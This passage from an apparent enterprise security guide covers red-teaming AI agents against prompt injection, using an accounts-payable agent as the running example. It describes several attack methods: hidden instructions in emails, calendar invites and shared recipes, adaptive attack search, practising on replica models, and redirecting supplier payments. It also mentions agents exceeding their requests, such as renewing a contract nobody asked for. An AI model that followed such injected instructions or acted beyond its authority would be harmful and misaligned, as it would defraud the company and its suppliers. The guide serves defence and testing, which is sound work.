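Now suppose the manufacturer tests its agent 100 times and no attack succeeds. The true success rate could still be above zero. If it were 1%, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that no attack would succeed in 100 attempts. The test can rule out higher rates, using a 95% upper bound, which is the rate at which 100 attempts would have only a 5% chance of producing no successful attacks. Solving (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05 puts this bound at about 3%. When no attack succeeds, dividing three by the number of attempts gives approximately the same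 bound.

At a success rate of 3%, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 5%, so the chance that 200 all fail is about 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. Those 200 emails would be only 2% of the agent's monthly mail.

The table shows how many clean attempts it takes to get more comfortable figures.

| Clean attempts in the test | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, at that rate |
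|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | over 99% |
| 300 | 1% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 45% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 18% |
| 11,700 | 0.026% | 5% |

The last column shows the worst case that the test has not ruled out, so the agent may be much better than the bound. But the business owner is accepting a risk, and a test of 100 attempts does not rule out that an outsider who keeps trying will almost certainly get a false invoice paid.

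Lowering the bound below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts with no successful attack. Software can send that many test emails overnight, so writing enough different attacks is the harder part. Sending thirty emails 100 times each would also make 3,000 attempts, but it would mostly show that the agent resists those thirty emails.

The calculation also gives the CISO a reason to limit how many times an attacker can try. If the mail system blocks a sender after five suspicious messages, the attacker has to keep finding new addresses. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, cutting the number of attempts from 200 to 20 reduces the chance of at least one success from 18% to 2%.

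### When attempts are not independent

In several tests of repeated attacks, success rates were well below what the formula predicts. CAISI tried each of its five attacks 25 times, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports figures from a Gray Swan benchmark for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The predictions in the table use the success rate for a single attempt and assume that attempts are independent.

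| Test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five goals (CAISI) | 57% | 25 | over 99% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | over 99% | 78.6% |

The likely explanation is that each figure is an average over easy and hard targets. If one of ten agents falls for an attack half the time and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 5% per attempt. The formula predicts that ten attempts on each agent would break 40% of them, but they would break only the weak one, or 10%.

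This shouldn't reassure the manufacturer, which has one accounts-payable agent rather than all ten. That agent may be the weak one, and if so, ten attempts would be more than enough. A published average doesn't show which kind of agent the company has. The best way to find out is to attack that agent repeatedly and examine each goal and entry point separately.

Attack attempts are also not independent of one another, which helps the attacker. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally fooled, the attacks worked again at least half the time on the Claude and GPT models. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts in the competition, but an attacker who had found an email that worked could send it again with about an even chance of success. After a first success, the manufacturer's losses could therefore quickly reach the weekly limit.

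The attacker also doesn't have to make the failed attempts on the manufacturer's agent. GPT-Red practised on a copy of the vending machine's agent before attacking the real one. A fraudster who knew or guessed which model the company used could rent the same model, build a rough imitation of the agent and fail a thousand times in private. The first hostile email the CISO's staff could see might be one that works, and blocking a sender after five suspicious messages wouldn't stop it.

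An attacker who can't identify the model behind an agent can still practise on a different one. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition across the models. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the hardest target, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had succeeded against one of the weakest models, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, never worked on Opus. So an attacker does best to practise on the toughest model available, and a company that tests its agent only with attacks that worked on weak models will overestimate the agent's security.

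### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run and is the same every time, so it is useful for checking whether a new model version is worse than the old one at resisting known attacks. It measures little else, because real attackers alter their attacks when they fail.

CAISI showed how large the difference can be by testing an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that researchers at ETH Zurich built for testing agents. The model was among the best at resisting AgentDojo's existing attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time. Staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on some tasks in a simulated office and testing them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model was the same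 in both tests, so the 11% mostly measured how well it resisted old attacks.

The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other settings, which simulated travel booking, banking and a workplace chat. An attacker might therefore succeed without knowing much about the company.

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences whose reported attack success rates were mostly near zero. They used software that repeatedly proposes an attack, scores the result and rewrites the text, and recruited more than 500 people to attack by hand. The attack success rate exceeded 90% for most of the defences.

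Two of the defences change how the text is presented to the model. One marks the trusted parts, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Training a model on examples of attacks protected it no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, the fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and the adaptive ones 96%.

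Filters were only slightly stronger. Adaptive attacks got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time, and past the fourth 71% of the time. In these tests the attacking software had access to each filter's confidence score for whether a text was hostile, which an outsider usually could not get.

Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats any tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attackers didn't know about the second run and 95% of the time when they did, so keeping the defence secret helped a little, but not enough to rely on.

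These rates can't be compared directly with the competition's. The competition's 0.5% and 8.5% are shares of all attempts, including failures, whereas an adaptive attack may fail many times before it produces the version that is counted. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the defences with one another, because they tested them on different tasks.

A CISO could fairly object to treating 95% as a forecast, because few criminals will put so much effort into robbing one manufacturer of $10,000 a week. But an attacker can spread that effort over many victims. In the competition, attacks built on a single template, with only small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, and apparently all came from one person.

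The need for skilled human attackers may not protect the company for long either. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that human participants together succeeded in every one of a selection of scenarios, while automated search succeeded in 69%. By July 2026, OpenAI had run GPT-Red on a replica of the Gray Swan competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, and the comparison may favour software because it can keep retrying. But it would be unwise to assume that criminals will have to write their attacks by hand.

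Nasr and colleagues conclude that testers can fail to break a defence but can never prove it robust. A test report is therefore more convincing if it describes how hard the testers tried. For the manufacturer, ten days of a skilled person rewriting each attack email that failed would be better evidence than 3,000 attempts with a public set of attacks, none of which succeeded. The 0.1% statistical bound from those attempts would apply only to attacks like those in the set.

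### Injection results in the 2026 system cards

A system card is a document describing a new model's abilities and the tests its developer has run. It is often the easiest place for a CAIO choosing a model to find figures on prompt injection.

OpenAI's September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra reports results on 1,810 attacks selected from Gray Swan's competitions earlier in the year. It estimates an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario succeeds, compared with 27.0% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests with GPT-Red, the share of indirect attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%.

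Both results show real progress, but the rate fell by a factor of 18 on OpenAI's test and only about three on Gray Swan's. Part of the gap arises because OpenAI's test counts single attempts and Gray Swan's counts sets of 15. On the rough assumption that attempts are independent, Gray Swan's rate for single attempts would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, which is still less than a fourfold improvement. A plausible reason for the rest of the gap is that OpenAI also trained Astra against automated attackers similar to those in its test. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had kept out of training, which would be a good precaution for injection tests too.

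Gray Swan's 1,810 attacks are also a fixed set. They date from April 2026 or earlier, so participants probably didn't write them for Astra, and the CAISI study suggests that attacks written for Astra would succeed more often. OpenAI has also dropped two older injection tests because recent models pass them almost every time. If a supplier still advertises a high score on last year's test, the score may be accurate but useless to a buyer.

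Anthropic reports lower figures for Claude Opus 5. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. If each scenario counted as one independent attempt, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 2.3%. On Gray Swan's test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

The 2.0% for Opus 5 and the 8.5% for Astra may not be comparable. Gray Swan has held new rounds of its competition throughout 2026, in which attackers face new scenarios, so two developers that cite "the Gray Swan test" may have used different attacks. They may also have used different safeguards. A CAIO who wants to compare the models should have someone run the same attacks on both, inside the agent the company plans to use.

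Newer models are not always more robust. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* says that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that this is mentioned inconspicuously in Anthropic's card, under a reassuring headline. But Mythos 5 did better than Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's test, at 2.6%, so whether it counts as progress depends on the test and the earlier model used for comparison. Simula found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

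A product name may not identify the configuration that a developer tested, either. Mythos 5.2 came out in November 2026, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Those safeguards may not affect how an agent handles a false invoice, but the CAIO should check the settings as well as the version before relying on a figure from a similar product's card.

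## Joint red-teaming, from finding to decision

A system card describes a model in its developer's settings, so the manufacturer still has to attack its own agent. In joint red-teaming, the CAIO's and CISO's offices share one test programme, in which they choose which agent to attack, test it, and decide whether it may run, so neither office can assume that the other has tested the agent against hostile emails.

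Published guidance covers parts of such a programme. Damore (2026), in *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI*, reports that more than 30 CISOs met weekly earlier in the year to work out how companies can adopt agents safely. The public version of their work, CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit* (2026), gives companies 30 days to define risk tiers, another 30 to begin pilots and a final 30 to approve agents for production. The roadmap includes a tabletop exercise, in which people talk through an imagined incident, but it does not include testing an agent with an actual attack, such as a hostile email.

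OWASP's top-ten list of risks for agents introduces the principle of "least agency", which means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks, according to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*. NIST plans "overlays" that would adapt its general catalogue of security controls to agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed the overlays for single agents and groups of agents as proposals, and the only outline available was for predictive AI.

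A company therefore has to decide for itself how the two offices should share a test. Deloitte points out that CISOs now must work across decisions they do not own, so it helps to name a decision-maker for each step. The table shows a division of responsibility that would suit the manufacturer.

| Step | CAIO's staff | CISO's staff | Business owner | Vendor | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
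| Choose an agent | List agents and their models | List what each agent reads and can reach | Explains the work | Describes its tools | CISO; the CAIO can add agents |
| Agree on harms | Propose malfunctions | Propose attacks | Ranks the harms | Reports known failures | Business owner; either office can add harms |
| Build a copy | Reproduce the agent | Check that permissions match | Supplies typical invoices | Supplies the same version | CAIO |
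| Set the rules | Name fragile systems | Write the limits | Names busy periods to avoid | Permits tests of its service | CISO |
| Attack | Explain the agent's design | Supply testers | Answers questions about the work | Answers technical questions | Test leader |
| Record | Measure how often the attack works | Check logs and alerts | Estimates the loss | Receives findings about its product | Test leader |
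| Fix | Change the model, instructions or design | Change permissions and filters | Changes the department's procedures | Updates its product | Business owner, from fixes both offices accept |
| Retest | Run honest invoices | Write new attacks | Checks that the work still gets done | Supplies the corrected version | Test leader |
| Decide | Advise on the model | Advise on security | Accepts or refuses the risk | Supplies written evidence | Business owner, unless an office blocks |

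### Choosing an agent and agreeing on harms

Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password-software company 1Password, recommends sorting agents by risk. In Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up*, she says that agents with access to sensitive data or production systems need continuous attack testing, while standard controls and periodic checks are enough for the rest.

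Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) was written for agent designers, but testers can also use it to sort agents quickly. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, Meta advises developers to allow an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision. The accounts-payable agent reads strangers' emails, looks up the company's purchase orders and schedules payments. It therefore has all three properties and belongs near the top of the manufacturer's list.

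Suppose the head of accounts payable now wants the agent to update suppliers' bank details again. Adding a tool voids the approval record, so the request starts a new test.

The company should agree on what counts as harm before red-teaming starts. Otherwise, people will argue about how serious a finding is when they already know whose project it will delay. Microsoft, whose AI Red Team helped shape OWASP's list, writes that agent failures are "bad outcomes" and rarely "bad output". A definition of harm should therefore describe an outcome, such as "a payment goes to an account that no employee has checked". "The agent followed a hidden instruction" is a poor definition because the agent might only have added a smiley to a note.

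The CISO's staff will probably think of thefts and leaks, while the CAIO's staff will probably think of malfunctions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for CISOs, describes an invoice agent that finds a document-signing subscription about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices aren't delayed. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Testing the agent only with hostile emails would not reveal this problem.

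The head of accounts payable can rank the harms, but the two offices should be able to add harms that fall on other people. If the agent reveals one supplier's prices to another, the department may lose nothing.

### A safe copy and rules of engagement

The testers should attack a copy of the agent that has the same model version, instructions, filters and limits, but uses invented suppliers and a fake payment system. The CISO's staff should check that the copy's login has the same permissions as the real one, because developers often simplify permissions for testing, and the testers would then miss any attack that relies on the removed access. The test invoices should look ordinary, because ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies, which recommend this kind of sandbox, warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation.

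Rules of engagement state in writing which systems the testers may attack, which data they may not touch, who knows about the test and who can stop it. The test copy should have no route to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's test agents had internet access, and some used it to act against real people and organisations. The vendor also has to agree to any test that touches its service.

Testers can use a copy to see what the agent would do. To learn whether anyone at the company would notice, they need a short exercise on live systems with a harmless payload.

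### Why testers should not report to the builders

The payments company Block ran a live exercise against goose, an open-source agent that it developed and its employees use. Block's *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* describes how its offensive security team tried to get into an employee's laptop through the agent. The testers imitated one example of recent malware that the company's threat intelligence team had described.

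The testers first hid instructions in calendar invitations, which goose would read when an employee asked about the day's schedule. They tried this for about five days without success. They then hid instructions in a "recipe", a package of prompts and settings that goose users share. Employees ran it, but a typo in the hidden text stopped the last step. Finally, the testers posed as outsiders reporting a bug to goose's developers, and an employee helping them ran the poisoned recipe. Block's detection and response team noticed the activity and isolated the machine.

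If the testers had reported to goose's developers, they would have found it hard to target those developers. A team testing its own product might also have stopped after five days without success and called the agent secure. After the test, the developers made goose display a recipe's instructions before loading it and strip out the invisible characters that had hidden the attack. The company also changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown senders no longer appear automatically.

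At the manufacturer, the CAIO's staff would find it harder to look for ways to break the agent because they would have promised a launch date and would know how they meant it to work. They should still give the testers the agent's instructions and explain its design, because an outsider might guess these details anyway and withholding them would mostly waste the testers' time.

Reporting to the CISO creates a milder conflict. Testers there may get more credit for alarming findings than for dull ones, and they may go easy on filters their colleagues set up. Ranking the harms in advance limits exaggeration. For the most dangerous agents, an outside firm can test the CISO's controls. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems with high privileges. The test leader should be able to take a report straight to the chief executive if either office wants to soften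 it.

### An email changes a supplier's bank details

In the manufacturer's test, the testers write 200 different emails in the packaging supplier's name. Some contain hidden instructions, and others only announce that the supplier has changed banks. In 20 cases (10%), the agent replaces the supplier's account number with one that the testers control. The fake payment system then pays the supplier's genuine invoices into that account.

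The record of the finding should include the emails, the agent's exact configuration, the number of attempts and what the agent changed. In this case no control blocked the change, and the CISO's staff find that it triggered no alert. The head of accounts payable estimates that the supplier would take a month to complain about missing payments, by which time the company could have lost about $40,000. The weekly limit of $10,000 applies to each supplier, so an attacker who redirected payments meant for ten suppliers could collect up to $100,000 a week.

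The CAIO's staff suggest a filter that screens incoming emails for hostile instructions. They install it on the copy, the testers write 200 new emails, and this time four succeed, or 2%. The filter cuts the success rate by four-fifths, but an attacker who sends 50 emails still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, compared with over 99% before. The expected loss from such an attacker falls only from about $40,000 to about $25,000, because a single success is as costly as it was without the filter.

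The CISO's staff suggest a rule in the payment system instead. The agent can propose new bank details, but the system keeps paying the old account until a clerk has phoned the supplier, on a number the company already had, and confirmed the change. Hostile emails may still get the agent to propose a false account 10% of the time, but the supplier will tell the clerk that it hasn't changed banks, and payments will continue to go to the old account.

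This rule also works against a polite letter that simply announces a new account and gives a filter almost nothing to detect.

The testers then try to get around the rule. They send an email asking the agent to update the supplier's phone number and, a week later, another with new bank details. The clerk dials the number on file and reaches a tester. Each change looks harmless alone, which is why OpenAI advises testing permissions in combination. The company extends the rule to contact details, and the attack fails when the testers repeat it.

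### What each fix costs

The table compares five fixes for this finding.

| Fix | Effect on the attack | Cost in usefulness | Who can impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to resist | Fewer successes, same payoff | Small, unless the model starts refusing honest requests | The vendor; the CAIO can switch models |
| Filter incoming text | Fewer successes, same payoff | Clerks handle honest emails that the filter holds back | The CISO in the mail system; the CAIO in the agent |
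| Remove the permission | Agent can no longer make the change | Clerks make every change by hand | The CISO, as a condition of authorisation |
| Have a human confirm new details | No payoff if the clerk checks independently | A phone call for each change | The business owner; either office can require it |
| Keep untrusted text from choosing actions | No added actions, but a false account number can get through | Slower and less flexible | The CAIO; the CISO can require it |

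Human approval often works much worse than it does in this example. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers used its coding agent, which asks for permission before it runs commands. During each session, the researchers replaced one of the requested commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

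Anthropic sells the product that did better. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, so they had less to lose than a clerk who handles an employer's money. Still, attention plausibly fades after dozens of similar requests. If clerks at the manufacturer spent a minute approving the payment from each of 10,000 emails a month, this would take 167 of the 500 hours that the agent saves, and by the afternoon they might be approving payments without reading them.

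Confirming bank details by phone is different because changes are rare and the call gives the clerk information from outside the email. If 30 suppliers a month change banks and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take five hours a month. The company has to decide which actions need a call and build that rule into the payment system. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise that the agent should not decide when it needs approval.

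Meta's rule offers three ways to limit an agent that has all three risky properties. The manufacturer could restrict its agent to trustworthy senders, but a criminal who has broken into a supplier's mailbox could still reach it. It could cut the agent off from company data, but then the agent couldn't match invoices to orders. That leaves limits on what the agent can do, such as the rule about new bank details. Meta acknowledges that the rule is hard to apply to background processes where human approval is disruptive, and an agent that handles 10,000 emails a month is one of these.

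*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that limit what hostile text can do. In the simplest, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results, so a document that an action retrieves can't steer it. This is very safe, but an agent built this way can't read invoices. In "plan-then-execute", the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads any outside text. An email then can't add an action, but it can still change the details of a planned one, such as the account number.

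CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, takes this approach further. Suppose a clerk asks the agent to process a supplier's change of bank. One model, which never sees the email, writes a short program to extract the account number and put it in the supplier's record. A separate model with no tools reads the email and returns the number. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, a hostile email can alter the number but can't issue instructions to the model that wrote the program. Before writing the number into the record, the software checks a policy, which could refuse any account number that came from an email.

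Papers disagree about how much usefulness an agent loses with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss on the AgentDojo benchmark as comparatively modest and the security as much better than that of filters on tools or defences that reword the prompt. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL and found that its policies blocked every attack but usefulness collapsed. Without the policies, 138 of 141 injections in one group of tests succeeded. The choice of model and policies may explain the disagreement, so the manufacturer would have to measure the loss on its own invoices. It should also expect delays, since *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than filters and prompt-based defences.

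Even a perfect version of CaMeL couldn't verify that a supplier had changed banks. In one of the two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, a document directed a payment, which CaMeL's designers consider outside the threats it addresses. *The LLMbda Calculus* found that four independent systems had trouble with the same few cases, and suggests that tracking where information came from cannot settle them. When the user has asked the agent to act on a document, the software can't detect that the document is false. The manufacturer's policy would have to send the new account number to a clerk, so the same phone call would still be needed.

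The manufacturer can therefore use the confirmation rule for this finding without rebuilding the agent. A design like CaMeL makes more sense for an agent with so many tools that nobody can write a separate rule for every harmful action. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect fixed plans to limit an email assistant only slightly, because its choice of actions should rarely depend on what strangers write. Fixed plans are more limiting when the agent has to see one result before it can choose the next step.

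### Retesting after a fix or a change

If the testers repeat only the emails that worked before, the builders can pass the retest by blocking just those emails. Anthropic avoided this when Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the check, and Apollo tested it again with attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. A retest should include new attacks, old attacks and legitimate work, since a fix can worsen the results on any of them.

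The company also has to retest when the agent changes. Wang suggests that any new model, prompt or configuration should automatically trigger a standard set of attacks, and that people should examine only the meaningful differences. That would be enough for the manufacturer if it made a small change to the agent's wording. A new model also calls for several days of attacks by human testers, because old attacks may work differently on it. If the agent gets a new tool or source of text, the offices should return to the list of harms, since an attacker may now have something else to steal.

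Some changes come from outside the company. An update may let a read-only connector change data, and OpenAI recommends blocking the new action until someone has reviewed it. The CISO's staff should also rerun the tests when researchers publish a new kind of attack. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that automated selection of attacks can cut computing costs by 42% to 58% compared with simpler methods.

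Nobody has shown how much this testing reduces losses. Koyejo acknowledges that no large long-term studies compare incident rates at organisations that use specific technical controls with rates at those that rely on broader governance. The case for joint tests is based on the weaknesses that exercises like Block's have found.

### Evidence from the vendor

A vendor's own tests can save the manufacturer some work. The CAIO should ask which version and settings the vendor tested, who wrote the attacks and for which model, how many of the attacks were distinct, and how often the product failed at legitimate tasks. OpenAI also suggests asking outside suppliers for their threat models and past security audits.

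Anthropic's test of auto mode shows why these details matter. The company hired Trajectory Labs to run 72 injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Trajectory Labs kept the scenarios from Anthropic, which makes the result more convincing. But it developed the attacks against an older model, so the test shows little about attackers who adapt their attacks to auto mode.

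About three weeks after Anthropic published the result, Willison wrote about an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that reportedly succeeded 80% of the time. The attack got Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to unpack an archive and run ordinary-looking code that loaded a malicious file. In some runs the agent noticed the malware and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent's attempt. A reader objected that this wasn't strictly prompt injection, because the model never followed a hostile instruction, and Willison agreed. Anthropic's result can therefore be accurate without covering this kind of attack, which a customer would want to know about.

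Good evidence from a vendor doesn't transfer responsibility for the agent to that vendor. OpenAI writes that a provider that runs an agent platform is responsible for the security of the service, while the customer is responsible for the data the agent can reach and the authority it has. This division suits OpenAI, but it seems reasonable, because a vendor is unlikely to know which of the manufacturer's suppliers had changed banks.

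### Running an agent before anyone has solved injection

A cautious CISO might argue that the agent shouldn't run at all until someone solves prompt injection. Every known defence lets some attacks through, an attacker needs only one to succeed, and a test that finds no successful attack doesn't prove that none exists.

Willison holds a narrower version of this view. In June 2026 he described a public challenge in which people sent an AI assistant about 6,000 emails trying to get it to reveal a secret, and none succeeded. Willison thought better training was making attacks much harder. He still advised against deploying any system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might succeed.

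A manager who wants the agent can reply that companies accept limited damage all the time. Banning the agent would return the work to clerks, who also make mistakes and fall for fraud. If prompt injection is never completely fixed, as David C of the UK's NCSC thinks possible, waiting for a complete fix would amount to a permanent ban.

This reply is sound only if something outside the model limits the total loss. The manufacturer's $10,000 weekly limit looked safe until the testers redirected several suppliers at once. If other agents use the same model, the same email may work against all of them, so the company should add up the losses it has accepted for each agent.

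Financial losses are also easier to limit than leaks of information. The company can repay a supplier, but it can't make a competitor forget the supplier's prices. The supplier would bear much of the harm from a leak without having agreed to the risk, so the head of accounts payable has less right to accept that risk than the risk of losing the company's own money.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models. They ask instead which useful agents people can build safely now. That seems a better question than whether to allow agents at all. An office assistant that reads outside mail, opens any file and sends messages without supervision should probably wait. The case for the accounts-payable agent is much stronger once the payment system limits its payments and holds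 new bank details for confirmation. Even then, the manufacturer would be taking more risk than ASD's ACSC and its partners advise.

The head of accounts payable still has to decide whether the agent should update bank details. If a clerk takes 20 minutes to make a change by hand, including ten on the phone call, 30 changes a month take ten hours without the agent and five with it. At $40 an hour, the new permission would save $200 a month, but the company would have to maintain the confirmation rule and retest it whenever the agent changed. The head of accounts payable could reasonably drop the request and leave bank details to the clerks, in which case the CISO wouldn't need to veto it.

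## Shadow AI: finding agents nobody approved

The manufacturer can test and limit its accounts-payable agent because it knows the agent exists. Shadow AI is AI tools or agents that people in an organisation use without its approval or knowledge. The name comes from "shadow IT", an older term for software or hardware that staff adopt without asking the IT department. Most staff who do this are only trying to get their work done. But the CISO can't check the permissions of an agent that isn't on any list, and no business owner has accepted its risk.

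### Four cases

The simplest case is an unapproved chatbot. A clerk pastes a supplier's contract into a chatbot through a personal account and asks for a summary. This sends the supplier's prices to a company the manufacturer has no agreement with.

An AI feature can also appear inside software that the company approved long ago. Suppose an update to the accounting package adds an assistant that reads invoices and drafts replies, and somebody switches it on without knowingly breaking a rule. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) treats such features as a separate threat because they add abilities that nobody has assessed. The federal rules in M-25-21 apply to the AI functions within a system, not to the whole system, so an agency should look at a new assistant even if the software around it is old.

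In the third case, an employee builds or installs an agent. A buyer at the manufacturer might put one on a work laptop, connect it to the company mailbox and tell it to chase late deliveries.

The last case is an approved agent that has gained new tools. This is easy to miss because the agent is already on the company's list and, unlike the accounts-payable agent, may not be automatically checked against its approval record.

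### Why agents raise the stakes

A chatbot receives what an employee pastes into it and usually does nothing more once the window is closed, whereas an agent needs continuing access to be useful. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant created by Peter Steinberger, spread quickly in early 2026, at first under the names Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, edit files and execute commands. In *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk*, Balilti (2026) explains that it kept its credentials in plain-text files, which any program running under the user's account could read. Malware could therefore copy the credentials for an employee's mailbox without tricking the agent. Balilti works for Token Security, which sells tools for finding such agents, but anyone can check the claim in OpenClaw's source code.

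An agent may also keep working when nobody is watching. If the buyer's agent answers suppliers overnight, a hostile email can reach it then, and nobody has tested how it would respond. If the buyer later left the company, IT would close the buyer's account, but a key the buyer created separately for the agent might still work.

Canale and Soulis (2026) argue in *Detecting Shadow AI* that agents also make shadow IT grow faster. Agents write scripts, schedule tasks and install components with their user's privileges, and some of the programs they leave behind are themselves agents. In the paper's model, growth becomes exponential once these programs multiply faster than the organisation retires them. Suppose every ten unapproved agents led to two more each month and the company removed one. The total would grow by 10% a month and double in a little over seven months. These rates are invented,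 and the model is an argument rather than a measurement. Still, it gives companies a reason to keep looking for unapproved agents, since a company can't deliberately retire an agent it hasn't found.

### Where to look

No single source shows every agent, and the useful ones belong to different offices. The table shows a typical arrangement.

| Source | What it can find | What it misses | Who usually holds it |
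|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Connections from the company network to AI services | Models that run on the laptop; laptops used elsewhere | CISO |
| Records of access granted to third-party apps | Agents connected to company email, chat or files | Agents that work only on local files or use an employee's own login | CISO or IT |
| Device scans | Known products, their settings and running agents | Personal devices, cloud agents and very short runs | CISO or IT |
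| Code repositories | Calls to AI services and lists of agent tools | Scripts that staff never upload | Head of engineering |
| Cloud and expense bills | Paid subscriptions and usage charges | Free tools and those that staff pay for themselves | Finance |
| Agent-platform registries | Agents built on that platform | Agents built anywhere else | CAIO |
| Staff declarations | An agent's purpose and the person who wants it | Whatever people forget or hide | CAIO and business owners |

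Network logs worked fairly well for finding shadow AI when it mostly meant chatbots in a browser. An agent's traffic is harder to interpret. Canale and Soulis point out that someone monitoring the network can see an encrypted connection, often to an address that the AI service shares with unrelated websites, but not which program opened it.

Records of third-party access can reveal an agent running on a computer that the company doesn't own. In an example from Balilti, an employee runs OpenClaw at home, connects it to the company's Slack workspace and uses WhatsApp to ask it about revenue. A scan of company laptops would miss the agent, but a Slack administrator can see that somebody has authorised an app to read internal channels, and can cancel the authorisation.

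Scanning for a known product is fairly easy. In February, Ullrich's *Detecting and Monitoring OpenClaw (clawdbot, moltbot)* (2026) already directed security staff to ready-made detection scripts. Balilti suggests looking for process names or a folder called ".clawdbot". A script that an employee has just written has no familiar name or folder, so a security team might look instead for suspicious behaviour, such as a program that holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands.

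But a lot of ordinary software does the same. Canale and Soulis ran 12 synthetic agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads five times each on one Windows workstation. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged every "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a non-AI service. Their own Agent Detector also identifies the remote service and checks the computer for agent settings. It flagged none of the twins and found every agent in most of the runs. This was a small test by the tool's designers, who say it can't rank detectors, but it is better evidence of why the behavioural rules failed.

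Timing was the detector's main weakness. It scans once an hour, and a scan caught an intermittently active agent only about one time in three. If the scans were independent, eight in a row would all miss the agent about 4% of the time. But an agent that works for two minutes at ten past every hour would escape every scan that runs on the hour, so the company should vary the schedule. The detector also misses agents inside WSL 2 (a Linux environment within Windows) and tool lists stored in a project's folder instead of the user's profile. Searching the code repositories could find many of those lists.

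Bills and declarations depend more on how people behave. Canale and Soulis cite a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 58% regularly used AI for work. More respondents reported using free public tools (70%) than tools from their employer (42%), and free tools don't appear in expense reports. In the same study, 61% had avoided revealing their use of AI. Declarations are still worth collecting, because a log can show that an agent reads the delivery schedule every morning but not why somebody wanted it to.

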